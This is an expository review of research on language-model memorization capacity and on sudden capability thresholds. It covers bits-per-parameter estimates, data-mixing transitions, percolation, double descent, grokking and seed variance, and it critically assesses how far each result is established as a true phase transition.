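In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies, each with a name and randomly chosen details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Excluding the name, each person's details carry about 47.6 bits of information. The wording changed each time a biography appeared, so that a model had to learn the facts rather than the sentences. They used each model's loss on the names and details alone to calculate how many bits it had stored. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the most efficient models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models from 1 million to 500 million parameters and for several designs.

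Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences, so there was nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. Each sequence had 64 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. If a trained model makes a sequence probable enough to describe in 300 bits, the model must have stored the other 404. The team added up the stored bits over the whole data set and tried larger data sets until the total levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

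The two figures don't conflict, because the tasks differ. Morris and colleagues' models only had to reproduce strings, while Allen-Zhu and Li's also had to learn how varied English sentences express a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the lower figure from the losses of unquantized models, although Morris and colleagues suggest that it came from quantization, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li tested quantization separately.

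Repetition probably matters too. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure falls to about 1 bit when each fact appears only 100 times. Most of Morris and colleagues' models were trained on each sequence many thousands of times. On their largest data set, where each sequence appeared only about 250 times, one model stored little more than half as much as it did on smaller data sets. Both figures are therefore lower limits on what a model could hold, and better training might raise them.

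Later measurements vary widely. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-token experiment on a model with 2.2 million parameters and got 3.95 bits per parameter. They then froze the model and trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters. Adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, depending on their size and where in the model they were placed. An adapter on an untrained model stored 0.71 bits per parameter, which rose to 3.23 when training could also adjust a single extra number that scaled the model's outputs. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method to small models trained to memorize random labels and found 0.785 bits. *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports 1.7 for a time series model and 1.0 for a vision model.

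Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) give the best example of why units matter in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*. They looked for the smallest model that could perfectly memorize a given number of random facts, and gave every person or thing in the facts its own token. Counting all parameters, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest data sets. Many papers leave out embeddings when they count parameters. Here the embeddings made up 99% of the largest model, and without them the same result comes to about 150 bits per parameter, far more than a parameter can hold. Comparing that figure with Morris and colleagues' 3.6 would wrongly suggest that Basareh and colleagues had found a much better way to store information.

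| Study | What the model memorized | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts seen 1,000 times | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts seen 100 times | about 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | the same facts, after quantization to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens, 16-bit training | 3.5 on average |
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens, 32-bit training | 3.8 on average |
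| Tan and colleagues | random tokens, adapter only | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts, larger data sets | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Song and Ye | random labels | 0.8 |

A 16-bit parameter can't hold more than 16 bits, which is a good reason to expect storage to grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. But this doesn't explain a value of 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter. If precision were the limit, doubling the precision should double the storage, but Morris and colleagues found that it added only 9%.

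The figure of 2 also matches an old result. Morris and colleagues mention that researchers had found a limit of 2 bits per parameter for single-layer networks decades earlier. The two figures are unlikely to have a common cause, because the newer one drops to 1 with less repetition.

A loose constant can still be useful if people include its uncertainty in their estimates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the facts a model can recall to estimate its size when the developer keeps that secret, and cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the theoretical link between knowledge and size. If a model knows 20 billion bits' worth of facts, that range implies 5 to 10 billion parameters. If it saw most of those facts only 100 times in training, the estimate is closer to 20 billion.

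### A critical share of the training data

Neither of those numbers involves a sudden change. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) claim that one occurs when developers mix a small, fact-rich source into a large amount of web text. They mixed invented biographies, like those Allen-Zhu and Li used, with web pages and trained models on 32 billion tokens of the mixture.

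A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of the training mixture. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only once their share passed 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, scored near zero at shares up to 30% and about 80% at 40%. When Gu and colleagues fixed the share and varied the model size instead, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size and then rose above 60%.

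The change also appears in the loss on the biographies, so the scoring rule didn't produce it. Too little exposure to the biographies doesn't explain it either. Gu and colleagues trained the small model 16 times longer at a share of 20%, so that each biography came up about 3,000 times, and accuracy still stayed near zero.

They explain the result as competition between the two sources for limited space in the model. Storing one more bit about the biographies lowers the overall loss by an amount that depends only on how often each fact appears. Storing one more bit about web text lowers the loss a lot at first, when the model still lacks common patterns, then less and less. A small model therefore achieves the lowest loss by giving all its space to web text. A model stores biographies only if it is large enough that another bit about web text would lower the loss less than a bit about biographies.

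This makes it possible to predict how the threshold moves. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as A/M^α, the value of a little more space is αA/M^(α+1). A fact is worth storing once its frequency in the training data exceeds that value, so

critical frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

If all facts in a source are equally common, each fact's frequency is the source's share divided by the number of facts. The critical share is therefore proportional to the number of facts and, as long as it is small, falls with model size in the same way as the threshold frequency. Because α is positive, doubling the model size more than halves the critical share. A figure such as 30% is therefore specific to one model size, one number of biographies and one kind of web text, rather than a constant.

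The argument also implies that the number of stored biographies rises continuously, with a sudden change in slope at the critical size, although Gu and colleagues speak of phase transitions. Past that size, all extra capacity goes to biographies until the model has stored every one. If each biography holds about 48 bits, 320,000 of them hold about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, storing them takes about 8 million parameters, or an 11% increase in the size of a 70-million-parameter model. The rise is so steep that it would look like a jump in a series of models spaced a factor of two apart in size.

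To test the predicted exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies. For each model size, they found the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80%. This critical frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. Separately, they measured how loss on web text fell with model size and got 0.283 for α, which gives a predicted exponent of 1.283.

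The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The observed exponent differs from the prediction by 0.13 and from 1 by only 0.15, and an exponent of 1 would just mean that a model twice as large can learn facts half as common. Unless the error on the observed exponent is well under 0.1, the experiment can't distinguish the two. The prediction also depends on how parameters are counted. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues cite a study in which including embeddings in the count raised α from 0.135 to 0.366, which moves the predicted exponent from 1.14 to 1.37.

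Gu and colleagues also tested published models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training data. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models knew facts that were less popular, and the relationship between model size and popularity roughly followed a power law. The exponent varied between families, but the theory allows it to vary, so this is a weak test.

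A more surprising prediction gives much better evidence for the mechanism. If learning depends on how often each fact appears, then removing some of the biographies while keeping their total share of the training data fixed should help, because each remaining one appears more often. Gu and colleagues found this in a 410-million-parameter model that had learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. The model scored 37% when they kept half of the biographies and 40% when they kept 56%, but nearly zero when they kept 62.5%.

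That collapse came from a drop of only 10% in how often each biography appeared. Under the formula, this drop raises the critical size by about 9%, or about 35 million parameters for a model of this size. Storing all the remaining biographies takes only about 20 million parameters. The capacity argument can therefore explain why the model went from storing most of the biographies to storing none after such a small change.

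Real sources contain facts of many frequencies, each with its own threshold, so Gu and colleagues expect averaging to blur the breaks. The competing text also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven tokens of junk with every useful one, and the model's capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold at 100 exposures but only 1.3-fold at 1,000. Longer training made up most of the loss, unlike in Gu and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because junk competes for space less strongly than real web text. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. A developer with a source below its critical share may therefore be able to fix the problem by labelling the source, without adding more of it.

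## Thresholds that theory predicts

Gu and colleagues called the sudden learning of biographies a phase transition. Physicists reserve that term for changes that pass three measurable tests:

- **An order parameter.** Some quantity measures how much of a structure has formed, and it is zero on one side of the threshold and above zero on the other. In a magnet, this is the net magnetisation, which disappears above a certain temperature.
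- **Sharpening with size.** The change gets steeper in larger systems, and becomes a true jump or kink only in an infinite one.
- **Shared exponents.** Near the threshold, quantities follow power laws, and systems that differ in their details have the same powers.

### Percolation and finite-size scaling

*Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (Saberi, 2015) illustrates a phase transition with a sheet of insulating hexagonal cells, wired between a voltage source and a light bulb. Someone replaces cells at random with metal ones. At first the metal forms separate patches, but eventually one patch connects the two sides and the bulb lights up. On an infinite sheet, this happens when exactly half the cells are metal. On a small sheet, the bulb may light at 40% or stay dark at 60%, depending on where the metal cells land. The chance that the bulb is lit rises along a smooth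 S-curve as the share of metal increases, and the curve gets closer to a step as the sheet grows.

An approximate calculation explains the sharpening. Three hexagons that meet at a corner form a group, which counts as metal if at least two of them are metal. If each hexagon is metal with probability p, the group is metal with probability 3p² − 2p³. Three of these groups form a larger group by the same rule, and so on. The table gives the probability that the final group counts as metal.

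| Share of metal cells | 3 cells | 81 cells | 6,561 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 57% | 74% | 99.9% |

Each grouping pushes the probability further from one half. The curve becomes 1.5 times steeper at the threshold whenever the number of cells triples. By this rough argument, the width of the transition in a sheet L cells across shrinks as L to the power −0.74, very close to the exact power of −3/4.

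Finite-size scaling makes this testable. In *Efficient Monte Carlo algorithm and high-precision results for percolation*, Newman and Ziff simulated sheets of square cells, 32, 64, 128 and 256 cells across, at least 300 million times for each size. They joined opposite edges of the sheet and recorded when a cluster first wrapped around it. By the power law, the transition on the largest sheet should be 4.8 times narrower than on the smallest. Theory also gives the exact chance of wrapping in a given direction at the threshold, 52.1%, so they estimated the threshold by finding where the chance in their simulations reached that value. Their estimate was 0.59274621 ± 0.00000013.

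If the scaling law holds, the curves for all sheet sizes should also coincide when plotted against (p − threshold) × L^(3/4). Some quantities must be rescaled vertically too. According to *Lower limit of percolation threshold on a square lattice with complex neighborhoods* (2025), the share of cells in the largest cluster must be multiplied by L^(5/48). At the threshold, this share therefore falls by about 20% as the sheet grows from 32 to 256 cells across, and it is zero on an infinite sheet. This means the share, which is the order parameter, doesn't jump at the threshold, even though the chance of a lit bulb does.

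The threshold is one half for hexagonal cells and 0.593 for square ones, but the exponents are the same for both. A threshold's location is thus the feature least likely to carry over to another system, which is a reason for caution about any proposed universal critical loss or model size.

An ordinary AI scaling curve can't be tested for sharpening because it has only one variable, and the test needs two. In percolation, these are the share of metal cells and the size of the sheet, and the test is whether the curve plotted against the share of metal cells gets steeper as the sheet gets larger. A researcher could run a similar test in AI by varying the amount of data at several model sizes, or the ratio of parameters to examples at several data-set sizes.

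Even with two variables, it is easy to misjudge what happens in the limit. Saberi describes a variant called explosive percolation, whose transition researchers first believed was discontinuous. They knew the system's rules exactly and could simulate it at many sizes, but finite-size effects made the simulations hard to interpret. A mathematical proof eventually showed that the transition on random graphs is continuous.

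### A threshold in linear regression

In linear regression, we can calculate a threshold exactly. Suppose we have n examples and want to predict a number that is a weighted sum of p inputs plus random noise of variance σ². We fit the p weights by least squares, which minimizes the squared error on the examples.

Noise in the examples throws off each weight, and the damage is worse when the input has little variation of its own. The other p − 1 inputs can imitate part of its variation, which leaves k = n − p + 1 independent directions. The variance of the weight is σ² divided by a sum of k squared normal variables, and the average of one over such a sum is 1/(k − 2), or 1/(n − p − 1). Adding up the p weights gives the expected excess error from noise:

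σ²p / (n − p − 1)

"Excess" means the squared error on new examples beyond σ², which no method can avoid.

Once p exceeds n, infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. The usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is also the one that gradient descent finds when it starts from zero, as *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (2023) notes. For this choice, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, proved that the expected excess error is

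σ²n / (p − n − 1) + B × (1 − n/p)

where B is the sum of the squares of the true weights. The first term comes from noise. The second arises because n examples can pin down only n of the p directions in which the weights might point.

With 100 examples, the noise term behaves like this:

| Parameters | Excess error from noise, in units of σ² |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 99 to 101 | infinite |
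| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Any single fit has a finite error, but the expected error is infinite because a few fits have errors so large that the average never converges.

These formulas assume that the relationship is linear, that the inputs are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, that the noise is normal and independent of the inputs, and that the weights are fit without any penalty or constraint. If the model leaves out some relevant inputs, their effect counts as extra noise.

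The regression threshold passes the physicists' tests. The training error can serve as the order parameter, since it averages σ²(1 − p/n) below the threshold and is exactly zero above it. The region of infinite expected error is three parameter counts wide for any n, which is 3% of n for 100 examples but 0.003% for 100,000. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) describes the limit of large data sets, where only the ratio p/n matters. At a ratio of 0.98, the excess error from noise is 98σ² with 100 examples, 52σ² with 1,000 and 49σ² in the limit. Close to the threshold on either side, halving the distance to it doubles the error, so the exponent is −1.

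Whether a model does better past the threshold depends on the inputs and the order in which it adds them. Belkin and colleagues consider a case with 40 training examples, 100 possible inputs, B = 1 and σ² = 0.04. If the model adds inputs in random order, the best model below the threshold uses none of them and has a total error of 1.04, while using all 100 lowers the error to 0.67. But if the importance of the inputs falls off as 1/j² and the model adds the most important first, the formula gives an error of about 0.12 with 14 inputs, far lower than with all 100. In both cases, the error still rises sharply near 40 inputs.

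### Neural networks and regularisation

Belkin and colleagues report the same peak, followed by a second decline, in several kinds of model, including neural networks. The regression formula doesn't carry over to networks, because a network's parameters don't act independently, so the point at which it can only just fit its training data may not be where parameters equal examples. Language models are also far from that point. Developers usually train them on at least 20 tokens per parameter. At 20, p/n is 0.05 and the formula would add only about 5% of σ², so it gives no reason to expect a spike in a language model's loss.

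Regularisation can remove the peak. Near the threshold, some combination of inputs hardly varies across the examples, so least squares in effect divides the noise by a number close to zero. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which adds a constant to that number. Belkin and colleagues cite a proof by Hastie and colleagues that the curve loses its double-descent shape when the penalty strength is optimal. The training recipe can therefore determine whether the test error has a threshold, even when the data and the number of parameters stay the same. Researchers who claim a threshold in neural networks should specify which recipe the claim covers.

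### Grokking and its critical data set

A small network sometimes gets every training example right but keeps failing on new ones for a long time before it learns to answer those too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studied it mainly in addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and has to add the rest.

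"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" describes grokking as a competition between two circuits, one that memorizes the training sums and one that computes the answer. Training includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which favors the circuit that can give equally confident answers with smaller parameters. The memorizing circuit needs larger parameters with every extra example, while the computing circuit does not. At some critical data-set size the two need equally large parameters, and above it the computing circuit needs smaller ones. The network is slow to generalize because the computing circuit takes longer to learn.

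This account led Varma and colleagues to four predictions, which they then tested:

1. Only memorization should get more expensive with more data. They trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize, and others that relied almost entirely on the computing circuit. For equally confident answers, only the memorizing networks needed larger parameters as the data set grew.
2. A network that has learned to compute should lose the ability if it continues training on too few examples. In these experiments, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero on small subsets, with a sharp change in between.
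3. The strength of weight decay should not move the critical size, because both circuits pay the same penalty. The accuracy curves for different strengths almost coincided, and the same was true on most of the other tasks they tried.
4. Near the critical size, some networks might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and partial accuracy. In 200 runs, with ten seeds at each of 20 sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six clearly did.

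The second result is the most persuasive. Networks often forget an old task when they train on a new one, but this network forgot when it was trained on fewer of the same sums. Without the theory, few people would have expected that. The fourth result is weaker evidence, since the theory allowed for partial generalisation but didn't require it.

The critical size depends on the network's starting point, however. Networks that had already learned to compute ended up at about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while one that started from scratch needed about 2,000 to do as well. Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept" for this reason. In physics, a threshold that depends on the starting point often indicates a discontinuous transition, as when water stays liquid below its freezing point. Here it could also mean that the runs were too short, because the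 time a network needs to grok rises faster than exponentially as the data set shrinks.

A good candidate for an order parameter in grokking is the strength of the computing circuit relative to the memorizing one. This ratio changed smoothly with data-set size, over six orders of magnitude. Test accuracy changes sharply with the ratio, so some of the apparent suddenness comes from the scoring rule. The circuits can also change well before performance on new problems does. In one run, the network had perfect training accuracy by step 200, and the computing circuit had overtaken the memorizing one by about step 1,500. The loss on new sums did not begin to fall until step 3,500.

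Evidence of sharpening is missing. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) repeated the addition experiment with networks of several widths, using 11 seeds at each data-set size from 2,000 to 4,000. A network of width 64 had a critical size of about 3,000 examples, and one of width 32 needed 4,000 for similar accuracy. Partial generalisation covered a range of about 1,000 examples at every width, so the transition didn't narrow as the networks grew. But these results are averages over seeds, and since each seed has its own critical size, averaging would blur even a perfectly sharp change. It may be better to enlarge the problem instead of the network, by replacing 113 with increasingly large numbers and checking whether the transition takes up a shrinking share of the possible sums.

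The theory also doesn't explain why networks sometimes grok without weight decay. And it explains a sharp change only when there are no intermediate circuits between the two. Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds. If so, a large language model could move from one to the next without a sudden change.

### Percolation in a made-up language

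Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, applied percolation theory directly to learning. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as "man", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall". The entities and properties are divided into ten classes, and an entity can only have properties from its own class. The training data include only some of the valid pairs, so the model has to infer the others.

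Suppose it has seen that a man can walk, that a man can be stoic and that a lawyer can walk. The shared property links the lawyer to the man, so the model can guess that a lawyer might be stoic too. Nothing links either of them to a telephone that rings. If we draw each pair as a line between an entity and a property, the model can infer any pair that a chain of lines connects. With few lines, there are only small separate clusters. Once the number of random lines passes roughly

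√(number of entities × number of properties)

one large cluster forms. For a class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that takes about 400 lines out of 162,000 possible ones.

The model wrote grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps, mastered the rules for verbs at around 1,000, and began to get much better at matching entities with descriptive properties at around 10,000. Its accuracy at this matching reached 30 to 35%, while Lubana and colleagues calculate that memorizing the pairs it had seen would give at most 20%. The accuracy curve has a kink at around 10,000 steps rather than a jump, and the largest cluster in their percolation model grows the same way.

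Percolation theory predicts that the number of training steps before the kink grows as the square root of the number of properties. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties and divided the training steps by its square root, the kinks lined up. This match is more informative than the exponent for biographies in the data-mixing experiments, which was hard to tell from 1. If the model simply had to see every property a fixed number of times, four times as many properties would delay the kink fourfold, not twofold as percolation predicts.

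The theory did less well on a second task, putting scrambled sentences back in order. The transition point scaled as the number of properties to the power 1.5, and doubling the number of entities raised the exponent to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this. They also averaged over only three seeds, and tested how the threshold moves, which is easier to predict correctly than where it lies. Their definition of emergence requires several tasks to improve together and the model to learn some structure behind them, but it doesn't require the transition to sharpen. The transition in the percolation model does sharpen as the graph grows, but the experiments don't establish that the same happens in the network.

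### Why induction heads form suddenly

Induction heads, the copying circuits that form early in training, need two parts in different layers. One part labels each token with the token before it. The other looks for a token whose label matches the current token and copies the token with that label. This explains why the change in the 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues appeared only in models with more than one layer.

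Neither part is much use alone, so training strengthens each at a rate that depends on the other. Varma and colleagues use the same mechanism in a simulation to make one circuit slow to learn. In the simplest version, two equally strong parts improve until their product, s, reaches 1, and s grows at the rate 2s(1 − s). If s starts at 0.0001, it takes 3.5 units of time to reach 10% and another 2.2 to reach 90%. If s starts at a hundred-millionth, it takes 8.1 units to reach 10%, but still only 2.2 more to reach 90%. On a plot of the whole run, the second curve looks more sudden, though both are smooth.

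The induction-head evidence therefore supports a steep change with a known mechanism, but it doesn't establish a phase transition, because there is no sign the change got narrower in larger models. The change also isn't always permanent. Varma and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues in which this kind of in-context learning later gave way to stored knowledge in training without weight decay, but persisted in training with it. Varma and colleagues suspect that the same competition between more and less efficient circuits is responsible, though they haven't tested this.

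### The claim about small transformers

The 2025 paper *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports a transition at epochs 230 to 250 of training. Noah Hong and Tao Hong trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, five times with different seeds. At intervals over 600 epochs, they generated text and marked each word as correct if it appeared in Shakespeare's text. At the transition, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply.

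Their main order parameter is the dispersion, the variance of a count divided by its mean. They cut the text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct words in each. For rare, random events the dispersion is 1. The dispersion of correct words started near 1 and ended well below it, while that of incorrect words started well below 1 and ended near it. They interpret this swap as a reorganisation of how the model writes.

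Simple arithmetic produces the same swap. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a fixed-length window has dispersion 1 − q, and the number of incorrect words has dispersion q. When a model goes from 10% to 90% correct, the first dispersion falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9, however gradually the model improves. The paper's other main statistic, the distance between the counts and a Poisson distribution (the pattern of rare random events), also depends on q. Both statistics therefore mostly track the share of correct words. The brief reversal in dispersion near the transition needs another explanation, perhaps a temporary drop in that share.

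The change is also wider than 20 epochs, since the growth in correct vocabulary speeds up from epoch 250 to 400. More importantly, Hong and Hong trained only one size of model on one text. They leave finite-size scaling, exponents and other model sizes to future work, so they haven't shown that the change gets narrower as models grow. Five seeds make it likely that this model learns to write words at a particular stage of training, but not that it goes through a phase transition. Repeating the experiment at four or five model sizes would take little compute and would show whether the change narrows.

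### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

Hong and Hong saw no transition in the model's loss. This doesn't count against their claim, because the loss averages over many skills and can hide a jump in one. Varma and colleagues describe a theory by Michaud and colleagues (2023) in which larger models learn more skills, and the jumps in individual skills add up to a smooth power law.

Suppose a model learns skills from most to least common, and lacking the k-th skill adds 1/k² to its loss. After n skills, the remaining loss is the sum of 1/k² over the skills it still lacks, which is close to 1/n. The next skill removes about 1/n², a fraction 1/n of what remains. After ten skills, each new one lowers the remaining loss by roughly 10%, which is easy to see on a plot. After 1,000 skills the reduction is 0.1%, and after a million it is 0.0001%.

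If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, this loss is inversely proportional to model size. More generally, if the k-th skill contributes 1/k^(1 + α), the loss falls as model size to the power −α. An α of 0.35 would match the corrected exponent for model size in DeepMind's experiments.

Matching a smooth curve isn't evidence for the theory, though, because a model that improved gradually at every skill could produce the same curve. The two possibilities differ only in the loss on individual skills. In Lubana and colleagues' experiment, the losses on separate tasks dropped suddenly when the model learned the rules for verbs, while the drop in the total loss looked smoother. The researchers had written the language themselves, so they knew which skills to measure. Nobody has a complete list of the skills involved in ordinary text, so a jump in one is likely to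 go unnoticed unless someone already has a test for it.

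## Replicating a threshold and predicting it in advance

Lubana and colleagues averaged their results over three seeds, and Hong and Hong used five. Most scaling curves for large language models use only one training run per model size. More runs can show whether a threshold is a property of the ability or of the particular models trained, but only if it is clear what result the new runs have to match.

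### What a replication has to match

A replication can try to reproduce the location of a threshold, its sharpness, or only the order in which abilities appear.

A claim about where a threshold lies needs to state in advance how close a second result must be to count as a replication. Otherwise, researchers can choose a tolerance after seeing that result. For example, three-digit arithmetic appeared at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs in GPT-3 and about 10²³ in LaMDA. The second figure is roughly five times the first, so it replicates the threshold if the tolerance is a factor of ten but not if it is a factor of two.

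A second model family could also show an equally steep rise at a different scale, or a gentler rise at the same scale. We can't tell from the LaMDA result whether arithmetic performance rises as steeply as it did in GPT-3, because the first LaMDA model clearly above zero used five times as much computation as the last one near zero.

The order in which abilities emerge is the easiest result to reproduce, and it doesn't require a threshold. If ten abilities all improve gradually and some are harder than others, they will still cross a 50% line in much the same order each time.

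What a replication tests depends on what the second experimenter changes. Repeating the recipe with new seeds tests whether the first result was luck, while training a new model family on different data tests whether the number holds outside the original recipe. A developer interested only in its own next model may not need the second test, but anyone making a claim about language models in general does.

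### How a gradual change can look like a jump

Suppose a model either learns a skill or doesn't, and the share of runs that learn it rises steadily across five model sizes, from 10% at the smallest to 30, 50, 70 and 90% at the others. Someone who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean jump, with only failures below it and only successes above it. If two researchers both see a clean jump, they will place it between different sizes 71% of the time.

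Zhao and colleagues trained models to add long numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. The most common score jumped from low to high at one size, while the share of successful runs and their average score grew gradually. A single run will probably land near the most common score, so a curve with one run per size would have shown a jump there.

Researchers trained models on a counting task, using 250 random seeds at each size, and looked for the most and least sudden scaling curves. With the same data and settings, one seed produced a sudden breakthrough and another produced nearly a straight line. These are the extremes of 250 curves, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical. Over some sizes, the average score fell as models grew because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. Some of the curves that dip before they rise, which Wei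 considers his best evidence, might have the same cause.

The addition experiment did contain one sudden change. Every run failed at the smallest sizes, but a group of highly successful runs appeared as soon as models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task, and it happened at sizes well below those where most runs succeeded. Their interpretation is plausible, but no size between two and three layers can be tested. Even if all 200 runs at a given size fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

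In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. New sentences then showed which rule each model had learned. With three layers, the 80 seeds clustered around 70% accuracy. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the larger models were more consistent, but not all of them learned the correct rule.

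The evidence for large language models is less direct. Zhao and colleagues tested 80 versions of a model on MMLU, but they had reset only the last layers, so the versions shared almost all of their training. The versions split into two groups when 10% of the retraining data came from MMLU. At 5% most versions failed, and above 20% all of them scored at least as well as guessing. For a model three times as large, 10% was enough for every version to reach that level. Nobody knows whether 80 full training runs would split in the same way, and the experiment is probably too expensive for anyone to run.

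### Ten seeds at five sizes

Smaller open models do have full repeat runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters, until each size had ten runs. Each run has its own starting weights and data order, and 154 saved checkpoints.

Average benchmark scores hardly depended on the seed. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both with 410 million parameters and sudden spikes in their loss during training. But runs with nearly equal scores often got different questions right. Agreement between two seeds' answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

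Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the same 50 runs to study individual abilities. In one test, the prompt lists the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and the model has to continue with 9. All ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Runs of the same size learned it at widely different points in training, though larger models tended to learn it earlier.

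The model's probability for the right answer jumped between one checkpoint and the next, so the scoring rule didn't create the change. To look for a cause, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns (which earlier tokens a model draws on at each step) of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the obstacle was learning which earlier tokens to draw on. The result is weaker evidence about abilities in general, since each test was a single prompt.

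To find each jump quickly, they assumed that a model never loses an ability it has gained, and they report checking that this held. It doesn't hold for everything in this family, since van der Wal and colleagues report that average accuracy fell later in training at most model sizes.

Some changes did come at the same point in every run. At all five sizes, models began to do better than chance at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, close to where Olsson and colleagues had seen induction heads form. The location was the same across seeds and sizes, but van der Wal and colleagues tested only steps 512, 1,000 and 3,000 in that region, so they could have missed differences of several hundred steps. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen found that sudden changes in the loss on individual tokens were surprisingly consistent across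 five runs. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared over 1,400 checkpoints and found the same sequence of changes in three architectures. Simple measures, such as how common a word is, explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word-level predictions.

Models seem to learn basic language statistics at predictable points, but they can learn a particular skill earlier or later than expected, or never. A benchmark average hides this variation because chance differences on individual questions cancel out.

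### A stable order of skills

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked whether different models learn skills in the same order. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string or turning "run" into "running", and 38 that combine simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They took models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and tested them about every 20 billion tokens of training, up to a trillion tokens. They counted a skill as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%.

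For each pair of models, they calculated the rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Across 45 pairs, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by changes of case, word endings, translation, and finally multi-step problems. Many of the tests have only 20 or 30 questions, so a checkpoint could pass too early by luck. But requiring three passes in a row lowered the average only to 0.79.

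The agreement depends on the fixed cut-off. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a skill as present once a model reached half, or 80%, of its own best score, the average fell to between 0.50 and 0.53. They attribute this to weak models quickly reaching half of a low maximum without being able to do the task. That seems right, and a fixed cut-off is closer to what people mean by having an ability. But a good part of the 0.81 must come from mixing very easy tasks with very hard ones, so a rank correlation within a group of similarly difficult tasks would be a stricter test.

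In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than its parts. This is less informative than it sounds, because a model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, independently, gets both right only 72% of the time. The combination will therefore pass 80% later even if the model learns nothing new about combining the steps. In three cases the combination appeared before both of its parts, and all three involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task used whole sentences and the combined versions used single words, which may have made the combinations easier.

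Liu and colleagues also predicted, without using a combined task's own scores, how accuracy on it would change during training. They represented each task by a pattern of activity inside the model, then estimated the combined task's accuracy curve from the curves of tasks with similar patterns. The predictions explained 68 to 84% of the variation, depending on the model, with typical errors of 7 to 20 percentage points. However, the method uses the other tasks' scores from the whole training run and extracts each pattern only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so it can't forecast an ability that no model has yet.

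These results support the idea that skills appear in a stable order. But the same skill appeared after quite different amounts of training in different models, so the results don't support a fixed scale for each skill.

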